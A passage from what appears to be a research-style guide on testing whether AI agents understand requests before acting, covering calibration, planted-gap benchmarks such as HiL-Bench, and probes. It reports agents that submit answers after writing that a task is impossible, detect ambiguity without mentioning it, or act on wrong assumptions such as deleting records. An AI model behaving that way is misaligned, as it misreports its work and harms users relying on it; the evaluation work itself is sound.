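Hathidara points out that the good calibration figures mostly reflect the model learning to state low confidence. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so answering "5.7%" every time would give a Brier score of 0.054, about as good as the trained versions. The rise in pooled AUROC is better evidence of learning. It came from the model recognising difficult tasks earlier, since within-task AUROC showed no reliable change. On a second text game, TextWorld, within-task AUROC did improve, by 0.07 over the first three steps.

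One way to test an agent's confidence in its understanding is to run the same request several times and compare the confidence it states when it interprets the request correctly with the confidence it states when it doesn't. For example, if an agent asked to clear out old invoices reports 85% confidence both when it plans to archive them and when it plans to delete them, its confidence reflects how clear the request looks and doesn't help detect a wrong interpretation. It can still help decide which requests need a clarifying question if it is lower for ambiguous requests than for clear ones.

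### Confidence in success and confidence in understanding

An agent that thinks "old" means more than 90 days can be 95% confident of clearing the old invoices, and be right that it can find and move every file it has in mind. The office worker would still call the result a failure. Leaving aside lucky accidents, the user gets what they want only if the agent has the right task and then does it properly:

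P(the user gets what they want) = P(right task) × P(does it properly, given the right task)

If an agent has a 0.6 chance of having the right task and, when it does, a 0.95 chance of completing it correctly, its overall chance of success is 0.57. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same result, but an agent with a 0.95 chance of having the right task has little to gain from asking the user.

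A single confidence score can be perfectly calibrated even if the agent misjudges both its understanding and its execution. Suppose an agent is certain it understands every request but expects to make execution errors on a fifth of them. It actually misunderstands a fifth and makes no execution errors. Its predicted and actual success rates are both 80%, but it never sees a reason to ask for clarification.

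Most published tests use a single probability for confidence. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), for example, includes a prompt for judging whether a customer-service agent "accomplished the user's goals correctly and completely". Misunderstood goals, wrong tool inputs and skipped confirmations all count against that same probability.

A result can also meet a fixed standard without being what the person wanted. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved two further conjectures as written but not as intended. In one, the wording allowed a quantity to be zero, which made the condition trivial. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a simulated user asked for a simple dinner made from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage, which met three of the four scoring criteria, but the user rated it 2 out of 5.

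### Asking two questions and scoring them separately

An evaluator can ask the agent "Is this the task the user wants done?" and "Can you do it?", and check each answer against its own result:

1. The agent reads the request, looks at the files without changing them, and writes down exactly what it intends to do. The evaluator saves this plan.
2. In one copy of the conversation, the agent states the probability that the user would accept the plan as the task they want done.
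3. The evaluator compares the plan with the reference, such as the user's verdicts on edge cases or a complete specification hidden from the agent. The plan counts as right only if it gets every important detail right, and the evaluator decides beforehand which details those are.
4. A fresh copy of the agent receives the complete specification and states the probability that it can carry it out.
5. That copy does the work on a duplicate of the folder, and the evaluator checks the result.
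6. The evaluator repeats this for many requests and calculates the Brier score, ECE and AUROC for each question.

Because the agent gets the complete specification in step 4, a failure in step 5 is probably due to lack of skill. Using separate copies keeps the answer to one question from influencing the answer to the other.

Suppose an evaluator does this with 40 requests and gets these results:

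| | Average stated probability | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the task the user wants done? | 90% | 24 of 40 (60%) | 45–74% |
| Can you do it? | 85% | 32 of 40 (80%) | 65–90% |

The agent is clearly overconfident about its understanding, while the five-point gap for skill could easily be due to chance. A single question about overall success would have shown that the agent was overconfident, but not whether the problem was its understanding or its skill.

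An agent's stated confidence that it understood a request won't reflect gaps it doesn't know about, such as the client in dispute. Training may not fix this. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual questions. On subjects far from the training data, the models' confidence tracked how consistently they gave the same answer rather than how often they were right. If that carries over to requests, an agent that always reads "old" as "more than 90 days" will be confident in that reading even when it is wrong.

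Matsnev has come closest to testing the two questions. At each step, the agent rated from 0 to 1 how incompletely the user had specified the goal, and separately stated its confidence in its next action. If the first rating was 0.5 or higher, the agent had to ask for clarification. Matsnev tested five models this way on household chores and online shopping, after removing details from half of the requests. The same models also did the tasks with an ordinary prompt that asked for a single confidence score.

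| Average share of correct decisions to ask or not ask | One score | Two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 58% | 68% |
| Online shopping | 32% | 49% |

Using two scores led to better decisions, but on shopping tasks it was no better than always asking, which would be right half the time. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the questions. The two-score prompt told the agent to "be meticulous" and to consider whether a real user would have an unstated preference, while the other prompt only told it to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same advice.

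Asking for the second score may also slightly reduce how many tasks agents complete. Across all the models and benchmarks, agents completed 28.6% of tasks with one score and 27.0% with two. Matsnev attributes the drop to agents putting effort into debating whether the request was clear. An evaluator could avoid this by asking the questions in separate copies of the conversation.

Matsnev scored the rating of the request mainly by whether the agent decided to ask for clarification, and the correct decision depended on whether a detail was missing. But an agent can guess the user's meaning from an incomplete request or misread a complete one. Checking its confidence that it understood therefore requires comparing what it planned to do with what the user wanted, as in step 3.

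## Hiding information and counting what the agent notices

Stated confidence can't reveal a gap the agent doesn't know about, but an evaluator who knows about the dispute can leave it out of the instructions and see whether the agent asks. The procedure starts from a task that the agent can already do:

1. Give the agent complete instructions and confirm that it succeeds.
2. Delete a detail or blur it, for example by writing "the usual place" instead of "the Archive folder". Record the answer on a list that the agent can't see.
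3. Run the agent with nobody to ask. It should now fail. If it still succeeds, either it could work out the detail or the detail didn't matter.
4. Restore the detail and confirm that the agent succeeds again. This makes it less likely that the failure in step 3 was just a bad run.
5. Remove the detail again, and add a person or simulated user who supplies it only if the agent asks. Count the gaps the agent asks about.
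6. Mix in some complete tasks and count how often the agent asks about those.

In the invoice task, the folder must contain at least one old, paid invoice from the client in dispute, or the agent will pass step 3 anyway.

### Why the test needs complete tasks

If a test includes only incomplete tasks, an agent that always asks questions looks perfect. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real software problems that human reviewers had judged to be fully described. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each that left out details. Agents received one version or the other at random, along with a prompt that mildly, moderately or strongly encouraged them to ask questions.

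| Model and encouragement | Asks when details are missing | Asks when nothing is missing | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 91% | 24% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, moderate | 91% | 95% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama tied at 91% on the tasks with missing information, but the complete tasks showed that Llama asked questions almost regardless of whether anything was missing.

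The prompt also strongly affects the score. With mild encouragement, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked about only 19% of the incomplete problems. These models are old, and current ones probably do better, but a score still needs to be reported with the exact prompt.

The complete tasks in this study were also easy to recognise because they were original bug reports, often with code and error messages, while the incomplete ones were short summaries. An agent could do well by asking questions whenever a report was short. A stricter test would include tasks that are short but complete, such as "Move the 140 files on this list to the Archive folder."

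### How HiL-Bench plants its gaps

The most carefully built test of this kind is *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, April 2026), which uses 150 software repairs and 150 database questions from existing benchmarks. The agent has to answer each database question by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total.

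| Kind of gap | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 42% | The user wants a count of "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick" |
| Ambiguous | 36% | The user asks about "countries in the Middle East", and people draw the region differently |
| Contradictory | 22% | The user asks about northern California schools but names southern ones |

Each gap had to meet seven criteria:

- **Realistic:** it could plausibly come up in real work.
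- **Critical:** without the answer, the result would be wrong or unusable.
- **Objective:** it has one exact answer.
- **Hard to guess:** there are too many plausible answers to try. Three retries after a failed connection wouldn't qualify, because that is a common default.
- **Independent:** the answer to one gap doesn't give away another.
- **Uncontaminated:** the answer appears nowhere in the files, tests or database.
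- **Natural:** it arises from the task, and a reasonable engineer might think to ask about it.

Elfeki and colleagues also checked each task as a whole. They kept it only if the reference models succeeded at most 5% of the time without asking questions, and at least one model succeeded close to 90% of the time when it had all the answers.

The agent asks questions through a tool, which uses a language model to compare each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the model returns the stored answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Each question can fill at most one gap, and very broad questions count as irrelevant. Real colleagues don't answer like this, but the fixed rules make the test easy to repeat.

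The tool sometimes rejects relevant questions. In a check against human labels, it recognised 91% of them. At that rate, an agent that asked one relevant question about each of four gaps would get all four answers only 69% of the time (0.91⁴), unless it rephrased the rejected questions.

### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions in two ways and then combines them:

Precision = questions that target a planted gap ÷ all questions asked

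Recall = planted gaps the agent asked about ÷ all planted gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each address a different gap. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%.

Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ (0.08 + 0.80) = 0.145, or 14.5%

An ordinary average would give this agent 44%. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything.

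But Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, and recall matters more for the invoices. Suppose one agent asks three useful questions, about what "old" means, unpaid invoices and disputes, but doesn't ask whether to archive or delete. It has 100% precision and 75% recall, so its Ask-F1 is 86%. A second agent covers all four gaps but also asks four useless questions. It has 50% precision and 100% recall, so its Ask-F1 is 67%. The first agent scores higher even though it may delete the company's records. An evaluator should therefore report recall separately and list the gaps the agent missed.

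Ask-F1 also ignores timing. An agent that deletes the invoices and then asks whether it should have archived them gets full credit for the question. For actions that can't be undone, a gap should count as noticed only if the agent asks before the first step that depends on the answer.

### The results in April and now

A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded. In April, all four models did well with complete information and badly when they had to ask for it.

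| | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database questions** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| **Software repairs** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 36% |
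| GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 28% |

The pass rates look worse than the recall figures partly because an agent has to fill every gap to pass, so it can notice most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. If an agent has a 62% chance of asking about each gap, independently, it will fill all four gaps in a task only 15% of the time (0.62⁴). Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 38%, which happens to match Claude's pass rate on database questions. The same calculation gives GPT-5.4-Pro less than 1%, far below its actual 17%, so the gaps aren't independent.

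The precision figures are less reliable than the pass rates. In a revised version of the paper, Elfeki and colleagues changed GPT-5.3-Codex's precision on database questions from 25% to 55%, while its pass rate barely changed.

Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the public ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. The margins of error are four to five points, so the order of the top three could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. The ranking has no stated metric, but its scores are probably pass rates, because those for the older GPT models match their pass rates and are far below their Ask-F1 scores.

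Progress since April is probably smaller than a comparison with the paper suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3% in the current ranking but 24% in older text on the same page, so the test conditions may have changed. Newer models may also have seen some of the tasks in training, since two thirds of them are public.

Asking for missing information still seems to be harder for agents than doing the work. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* lists Claude Opus 5 at 57.0% on HiL-Bench and 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of software tasks. The two benchmarks use different tasks and different agent software, so the 42-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much the missing information lowers the score.

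### How the models failed

Elfeki and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts from the April runs. The GPT models typically formed a wrong belief and acted on it. They asked fewer than two questions per task, and access to the question tool hardly changed how they failed. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad, but only 2.7 per software task. Claude explored at length and sometimes wrote that a task was impossible but submitted an answer anyway.

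This last pattern is interesting because noticing a gap doesn't help if the agent does nothing about it, but the evidence is thin. The paper reports that Claude recognized it was stuck in 45% of one class of failures, which is only nine of 20 attempts, in runs where it could not ask questions. With the question tool, the count was eight of 20.

An evaluator shouldn't assume that a pattern found on one kind of task will hold on another. The paper describes these patterns as stable properties of each model, but Claude's precision fell from 62% on database questions to 28% on software repairs.

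An agent can also ask a good question and then make poor use of the answer. To measure this, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions about the shortened software problems and compared their success rates with those on the complete versions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded up to 80% as often as they did with complete information, while the figure for Llama was 54%. The two Claude models got almost the same amount of information from the user, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the problems and Haiku solved 26.8%.

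Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files it needed to change, got the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway. It solved 40% of the problems where it had obtained file locations and 48% of the others. It may have asked for locations mainly on harder problems, but the later searches suggest that it wasn't using the answers.

### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, a small open model, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that found a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

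| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Database questions: Ask-F1 | 18% | 46% |
| Database questions: passed | 11% | 24% |
| Software repairs: Ask-F1 | 4% | 21% |
| Software repairs: passed | 1% | 7% |

Both precision and recall improved, so the model didn't simply ask more questions. Training on database questions also helped with software repairs, and vice versa, though by less. There were only 30 test tasks of each kind, so the increases in the pass rate amount to about four more database questions and two more repairs.

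The reward favors asking questions. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, so a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 15% chance of finding a new gap. Every training task also had gaps, so the model was never rewarded for recognizing a complete request. Testing it on tasks without gaps would show whether it asks unnecessary questions.

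### Gaps that appear only when the agent looks around

The most important HiL-Bench result for measuring understanding in advance comes from a small side experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 could ask about the database questions but couldn't look at the database or its documentation. Its recall, the share of gaps it found, was 11%, down from 63% when it could explore both.

The drop was largest for missing and ambiguous details. For example, a request for each school's "overall" rating sounds clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven similar rating columns. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because the conflicting statements often both appear in the question.

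The 11% comes from one model on one kind of task, so it isn't a fixed limit. A better model might ask what "quick" means for a pit stop without seeing any data, but no model can ask which of seven columns to use before it knows there are seven. A single check based on the request alone can therefore miss questions that only the data would raise, so a good result on it is weak evidence that the agent has understood the task.

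The remedy is to let the agent explore without changing anything, and to check its understanding more than once.

| When the evaluator checks | What the agent could notice about the invoices |
|---|---|
| After it reads the request | "Old" and "clear out" are vague |
| After it explores with read-only access | Some invoices are unpaid, and one subfolder is named "In dispute" |
| Just before it moves the first file | The archive already contains a file with the same name |
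| Whenever something unexpected turns up | One "invoice" is really a credit note |

The evaluator can calculate recall separately for each stage. An agent that has opened the "In dispute" folder and still doesn't ask has missed a clear warning. Some problems only appear once the work starts, so it helps to give the agent a trial run on a copy of the folder as well as read-only access.

Exploring first can also save the user's time. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 looked through the code before asking roughly four questions per problem. Qwen 3 Coder asked six straight away, including some that the code could have answered, and obtained only slightly more information. Another benchmark, *No More, No Less*, puts the missing detail in the environment, so the agent can find it without asking the user.

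### Separating important gaps from harmless ones

HiL-Bench contains only gaps that stop the agent from succeeding, but real requests also leave out many details that don't matter. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used trial runs to tell the two apart. They removed details from tasks in three benchmarks and ran agents several times on each incomplete version. A gap was *critical* if the agents always failed, *divergent* if the results varied, and *benign* if the agents always succeeded. The final set has 285 incomplete tasks.

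The table below averages the pass rates of five models on the 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, again allowing three attempts.

| Kind of gap | Full instructions | Gap, nobody to ask | Gap, user available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (50 tasks) | 95% | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent (30 tasks) | 97% | 65% | 73% |
| Benign (20 tasks) | 97% | 94% | 94% |

Letting the agent ask questions made a large difference for critical gaps and no difference for benign ones, so an evaluator can count questions about benign gaps as unnecessary.

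The labels depend on which models did the trials. On software tasks with gaps labelled critical, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without asking 45% of the time, possibly by working out the missing details from the code, while GPT-5.2 never did. An evaluator should therefore repeat step 3 with the agent being tested.

Agents can do worse when a detail is made vague than when it is deleted. In one office task, the user wanted table headings in a particular shade of sky blue. The vague version asked for "a specific shade of blue", while the version without the detail asked only for a color change. Across 233 incomplete office tasks, agents using one model passed 19% when the detail was vague and 30% when it was deleted. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague wording encourages agents to guess confidently, while a deletion can leave a gap that they notice. A test should include both vague and deleted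 details.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told the agent about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when told the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told the user was very busy. The questions also helped less on the busy user's tasks. How many questions are worth asking is a separate decision, but two agents' scores are comparable only if both were given the same description of the user.

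### Rules that the user never mentions

Some requests still look complete after a detail is removed. Without the age range, "find all customers aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all customers", which is a sensible task. Pu and colleagues filter out cases like this because an agent that finds every customer has completed the task as written. HiL-Bench similarly rejects requirements that no reasonable engineer would think to ask about.

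These exclusions make the tests fairer, but they also remove one of the most dangerous kinds of gap, where nothing in the request suggests that information is missing. For example, an agent told to "archive the paid invoices from before this tax year" can't tell from those words that one client is in dispute. It could score very well on HiL-Bench and still archive that client's invoices.

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) left such gaps in the tasks. They wrote one complete and six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks. In the incomplete versions, the goal, context or set of rules was either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models, each with four *harnesses* (the software that manages a model's tools and the text it sees), for a total of 20,160 runs.

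| What the instructions lacked | Finished the task | Followed the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Clear rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Any mention of the rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the rules were missing, agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but every finished task broke a rule. An evaluator who checked only whether the work was done would have missed this. Counting these tasks as failures is harsh, since nobody had told the agents the rules, but it realistically reflects what happens when a user forgets to mention one.

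Agents also rarely asked for information. They did so in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete runs with three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% with the fourth, NullClaw. The average rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, mostly because of NullClaw. The score therefore applies to a model and harness together, and the test needs to be rerun if the harness changes.

Nobody answered the agents' requests in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced each run that contained a request with the same system's results on the complete task. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing. These estimates assume that one request would get the user to supply all the missing information, so real gains would probably be smaller.

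An open question such as "Is there anything in this folder I should leave alone?" might get the office worker to mention the dispute, but HiL-Bench would probably count the question as irrelevant because it doesn't target a particular gap. An evaluator who cares about unstated rules should let the user answer such questions and give the agent credit if the answer reveals a rule.

### When a stated assumption is as good as a question

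An agent that notices a gap can also state an assumption and carry on. Wen, Dong and colleagues studied this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), using deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They removed or blurred details in research questions, such as the time period or a technical term, and sorted the agents' responses into *Ask*, *Assume* and *Unaware*. *Unaware* means the agent showed no sign of noticing a gap.

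All three agents failed to notice the missing information more often than they asked about it or made an assumption. When they noticed a gap, they usually stated an assumption and wrote the full report. The reports covered less of what the user wanted, but their citations were about as accurate as before, so a reader couldn't have spotted the problem by checking the sources.

In three of the four conditions, report quality fell further when the agent had stated an assumption than when it was unaware of the gap in the question. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the serious gaps, where any guess is likely to be wrong, and miss the mild ones, where a guess often works. The result therefore doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse. A fairer comparison would use the same incomplete question in two runs, with the agent asking for the missing information in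 one and stating an assumption in the other. The agents also weren't told that a question might be incomplete, which may have made them less likely to ask.

A stated assumption can be as good as a question if the user sees it in time and can easily correct it. "I've taken 'old' to mean before this tax year, and I'll move these 140 files at five o'clock unless you tell me otherwise" is a question with a default answer. If the agent states the assumption only in a report after it has moved the files, the user learns what went wrong too late to prevent it.

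The assumption must also be likely to be right, because users overlook wrong ones. If an agent's assumptions are right 80% of the time and the user misses half of the wrong ones, the agent will act on a wrong assumption 10% of the time. That rate may be fine for archiving files but is far too high for deleting them. Asking is safer before a deletion because the agent can't continue until the user answers, although users sometimes answer carelessly too.

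Assumptions are least useful when a gap has too many plausible answers to guess the right one, as in HiL-Bench. The benchmark gives no credit for assumptions, which makes sense for its tasks but would be too strict for office work, where sensible defaults are often good enough.

For each piece of information hidden from the agent, an evaluator can record one of four results: the agent asked about it, assumed it correctly, assumed it wrongly or didn't notice it was missing. If the agent states a wrong assumption and the user corrects it before the agent acts, the evaluator can count that as a question. The evaluator should also count stated assumptions about things that were never in doubt, because a long list of these makes it harder for the user to find the assumption that matters.

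## Validating an agent's own report that it understands enough

Hiding information works as a test only when the evaluator knows what is hidden. In everyday use nobody knows what the request leaves out, and the only warning before the agent starts may be its own *self-assessment*, which could be a statement such as "I understand enough to begin", a low confidence score, or a decision to ask a question. There is a serious argument that this warning will be missing when the user most needs it.

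### Can an agent tell that it has misunderstood?

An agent that misreads "clear out" as "delete" uses the same process to judge whether that reading is sensible, so whatever led to the misreading will probably make it look right on review. And if the agent never considered another meaning, it has no alternative to make it doubt the one it chose.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) makes the second point more precise by separating ambiguity from missing information. A careful reader can find the competing readings of an ambiguous request in its wording. When information is missing, nothing in the wording shows it, so a model can assume a value without asking or saying so and still answer confidently. That would make the dispute much harder to notice than the vagueness of "old".

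An agent can know something is missing without knowing what it is. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every sentence in their new book but also believes the book contains a mistake, because readers found mistakes in the earlier ones. An agent asked to tidy a shared folder could likewise think each detail of its plan is right and still expect the plan to be wrong somewhere, because such requests usually turn out to have an exception. Past requests are also some guide to what a new one omits, because users often leave out what seems obvious to them, as Pranav M R and colleagues point out.

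This reply works, but it establishes less than it first seems to. A past error rate describes a kind of request, and the office could keep it in a spreadsheet. If agents misread 40% of folder requests, that rate supports the same 40% warning on every folder request and can't identify which ones an agent is about to misread.

The sceptic can fully prove their case only by showing that, among requests of one kind, the agent's report predicts errors no better than that kind's average error rate. Anyone relying on past error rates has to show that rates from earlier users hold for new ones. A developer who claims that an agent can detect its own misreadings has to show that its warnings predict them better than the average error rate does within a single kind of request. The closest evidence so far is Hathidara's comparison of attempts at the same household chore, which found only a weak signal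 and measured success at the chore rather than understanding of the request.

### Six steps for testing the report

1. **Fix the claim.** "I understand enough" could mean that the user would accept the plan, that every important detail is right, or that no question is worth asking. The evaluator picks one, along with the exact prompt, the moment at which the agent answers, and the score that counts as a warning. Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results makes the agent look better than it is.
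2. **Get a reference that the agent had no part in**, such as the user's verdicts on held-out invoices. Tests that the agent wrote itself don't qualify.
3. **Compare the report with simple baselines:** the length of the request, the agent's average error rate, and another model's judgment of whether the request is clear.
4. **Repeat the test on new users and new kinds of task**, keeping the same cut-off.
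5. **Plant a gap, then fill it.** The agent should become less confident and then recover. Rewording the request without removing anything should make no difference.
6. **Check whether the report predicts harm.** The agent carries out its plan on a copy of the folder every time, even when it has said that it doesn't understand. Otherwise the evaluator only sees results for the requests the agent felt sure about.

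Suppose an evaluator has completed the first two steps for 100 requests like the one about the invoices. The agent misunderstood 40 of them. It flagged 30 requests as unclear, and 20 of those flags were correct.

| | Misunderstood | Understood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Sensitivity = misunderstood requests that the agent flagged ÷ all misunderstood requests = 20 ÷ 40 = 50%

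Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags = 20 ÷ 30 = 67%

Misunderstanding rate among unflagged requests = 20 ÷ 70 = 29%

The 29% matters most to the office worker, who will let the agent go ahead whenever it raises no flag. If the agent never raised flags, the risk would be 40%, so the absence of a flag is only mildly reassuring. The flags do carry information, since a gap as large as 67% against 29% would rarely arise by chance. But 100 requests are too few to estimate the 29% precisely, and its 95% interval runs from 19% to 40%.

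Precision also changes with the kind of request. Suppose the agent moves to simpler work, where it misunderstands only 10 requests in 100, and it still flags half of the misunderstood requests and a sixth of the others. It now raises 5 correct flags and 15 false ones, so its precision drops to 25%, even though it detects misunderstandings as well as before. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate (10 ÷ 60, or 17%) are therefore better measures to carry over to a new setting, though they may change too.

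Simple baselines can be hard to beat. Flagging 30 requests at random would catch 12 of the 40 misunderstandings on average. Suppose that half of the 100 requests involve moving or removing files, and that the agent misunderstood 30 of those 50 but only 10 of the rest. A rule that flags every request to move or remove files catches 30 of the 40 misunderstandings and leaves a 20% error rate among the unflagged requests. Both figures are better than the agent's, but the rule causes 20 more interruptions. If the rule may flag only 30 requests, chosen at random from those 50, it catches 18 misunderstandings on average. The agent's own report caught 20, so assessing requests individually caught about two more.

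The sixth step can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose that 8 of the 40 misunderstandings would have led the agent to delete files, and that it flagged only 2 of these. Another agent that flagged all 8 and none of the other 32 would have a sensitivity of 20% instead of 50%, but most offices would be safer with it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) addresses this concern by pairing tasks on which the agent should hold back with similar ones on which it should act, and running them in a working environment. It therefore measures whether agents ask when the answer matters to the action.

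### Ambiguity that models detect but don't mention

A model may recognise that a question is unclear and answer it anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One example is "Who played Annie?", since different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge the questions, most of the models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer them, even the models that sought clarification most often did so in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions.

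The contrast is probably overstated. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent knowledge is just a tendency to say "ambiguous". The researchers had also told the models to answer, and the models are old (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the best). Giving a model relevant background passages made it even less likely to ask, which is still worth testing on current agents. Access to a folder of invoices could have the same effect, although it also lets an agent discover gaps that aren't apparent from the request.

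Researchers can also look for ambiguity inside the model. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions and tested them on 1,000 of each. For three small open models, the probes classified 91–97% of the questions correctly. Altering the few values that carried most of the signal made the models more likely to decline or ask for clarification instead of answering. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found that probes sometimes exceeded 90% accuracy on deliberately tricky ambiguous sentences, where asking the model directly was unreliable.

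These probes detect a property of the wording. The clear questions in the first study included details, such as a time or a place, that the ambiguous ones lacked, so a program that only looked for dates and place names might also do quite well. More importantly, an agent can understand an ambiguous request or misunderstand a clear one.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect less from probes for misunderstanding. A model's hidden states must contain its decision about whether to refuse, because the model makes that decision, but they needn't represent whether its answer is correct, which depends on the world outside the model. In the paper's tests, a probe predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than simple features of the prompt did, which was within the noise. Whether the agent has understood the office worker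 also depends on something outside the agent.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding hidden states to the signals available from the output raised AUROC slightly, by between 0.002 and 0.06. An evaluator should therefore look at the agent's output probabilities before building a probe.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises, which it did in half the cases. The model said "yes" every time, yet a probe of its hidden states told valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. Most of this information was also in the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", which had an AUROC of 0.89. "Yes" always had the higher probability, but by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cut-off for answering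 "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to hidden states. In a larger model, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities shrank to 0.008.

An agent that says "I understand" to every request may have the same fault. If its probability of saying so is 0.99 for some requests and 0.90 for others, the evaluator can test whether a cut-off of 0.95 separates the requests it has understood from those it hasn't. This can't help when the agent has no internal signal of whether it has understood. On a task that required following a path too long for the model to track, Villuri and colleagues got only 0.58 from the probe. The result is likely to be similar for a request that never mentions the dispute, unless the agent has learned that such requests tend to have exceptions.

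Probes also need the fourth step, testing on new material. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) trained a probe to predict when a web agent would invent an element that wasn't on the page. The probe became much less accurate when the researchers changed only the format of the list of actions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studied probes for harmful requests and found that a cut-off set on one dataset didn't carry over to another. On new prompts, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful.

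Filling a gap might not show up in the model's hidden states either. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) used invented words to compare ambiguous words with general ones. Clarifying an ambiguous word changed the hidden states, but making a general word more specific had little detectable effect. The two meanings may have been too similar for the probe to separate. Still, an evaluator who uses a probe in the fifth step should test it on both kinds of gap.

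Even an accurate internal warning doesn't guarantee a better result. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had models ask questions while solving maths problems. A probe on the model's state before and after it wrote a question predicted reasonably well, before anyone had replied, whether its final answer would be right. But when the researchers used the probe to decide when to step in, the questions and answers were as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to fix a wrong one. In most of these tests the same model played both student and teacher, so the replies contained no new information. A question to the office worker should help more, because they have information the model lacks.

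### What introspection research supports

If an agent's report has no connection to its internal state, it may only be repeating what a careful assistant would be expected to write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for this connection by adding the pattern for a concept, such as the concept of text in capital letters, to a model's internal activity. Lindsey told the model this might happen and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed straight away and named the concept.

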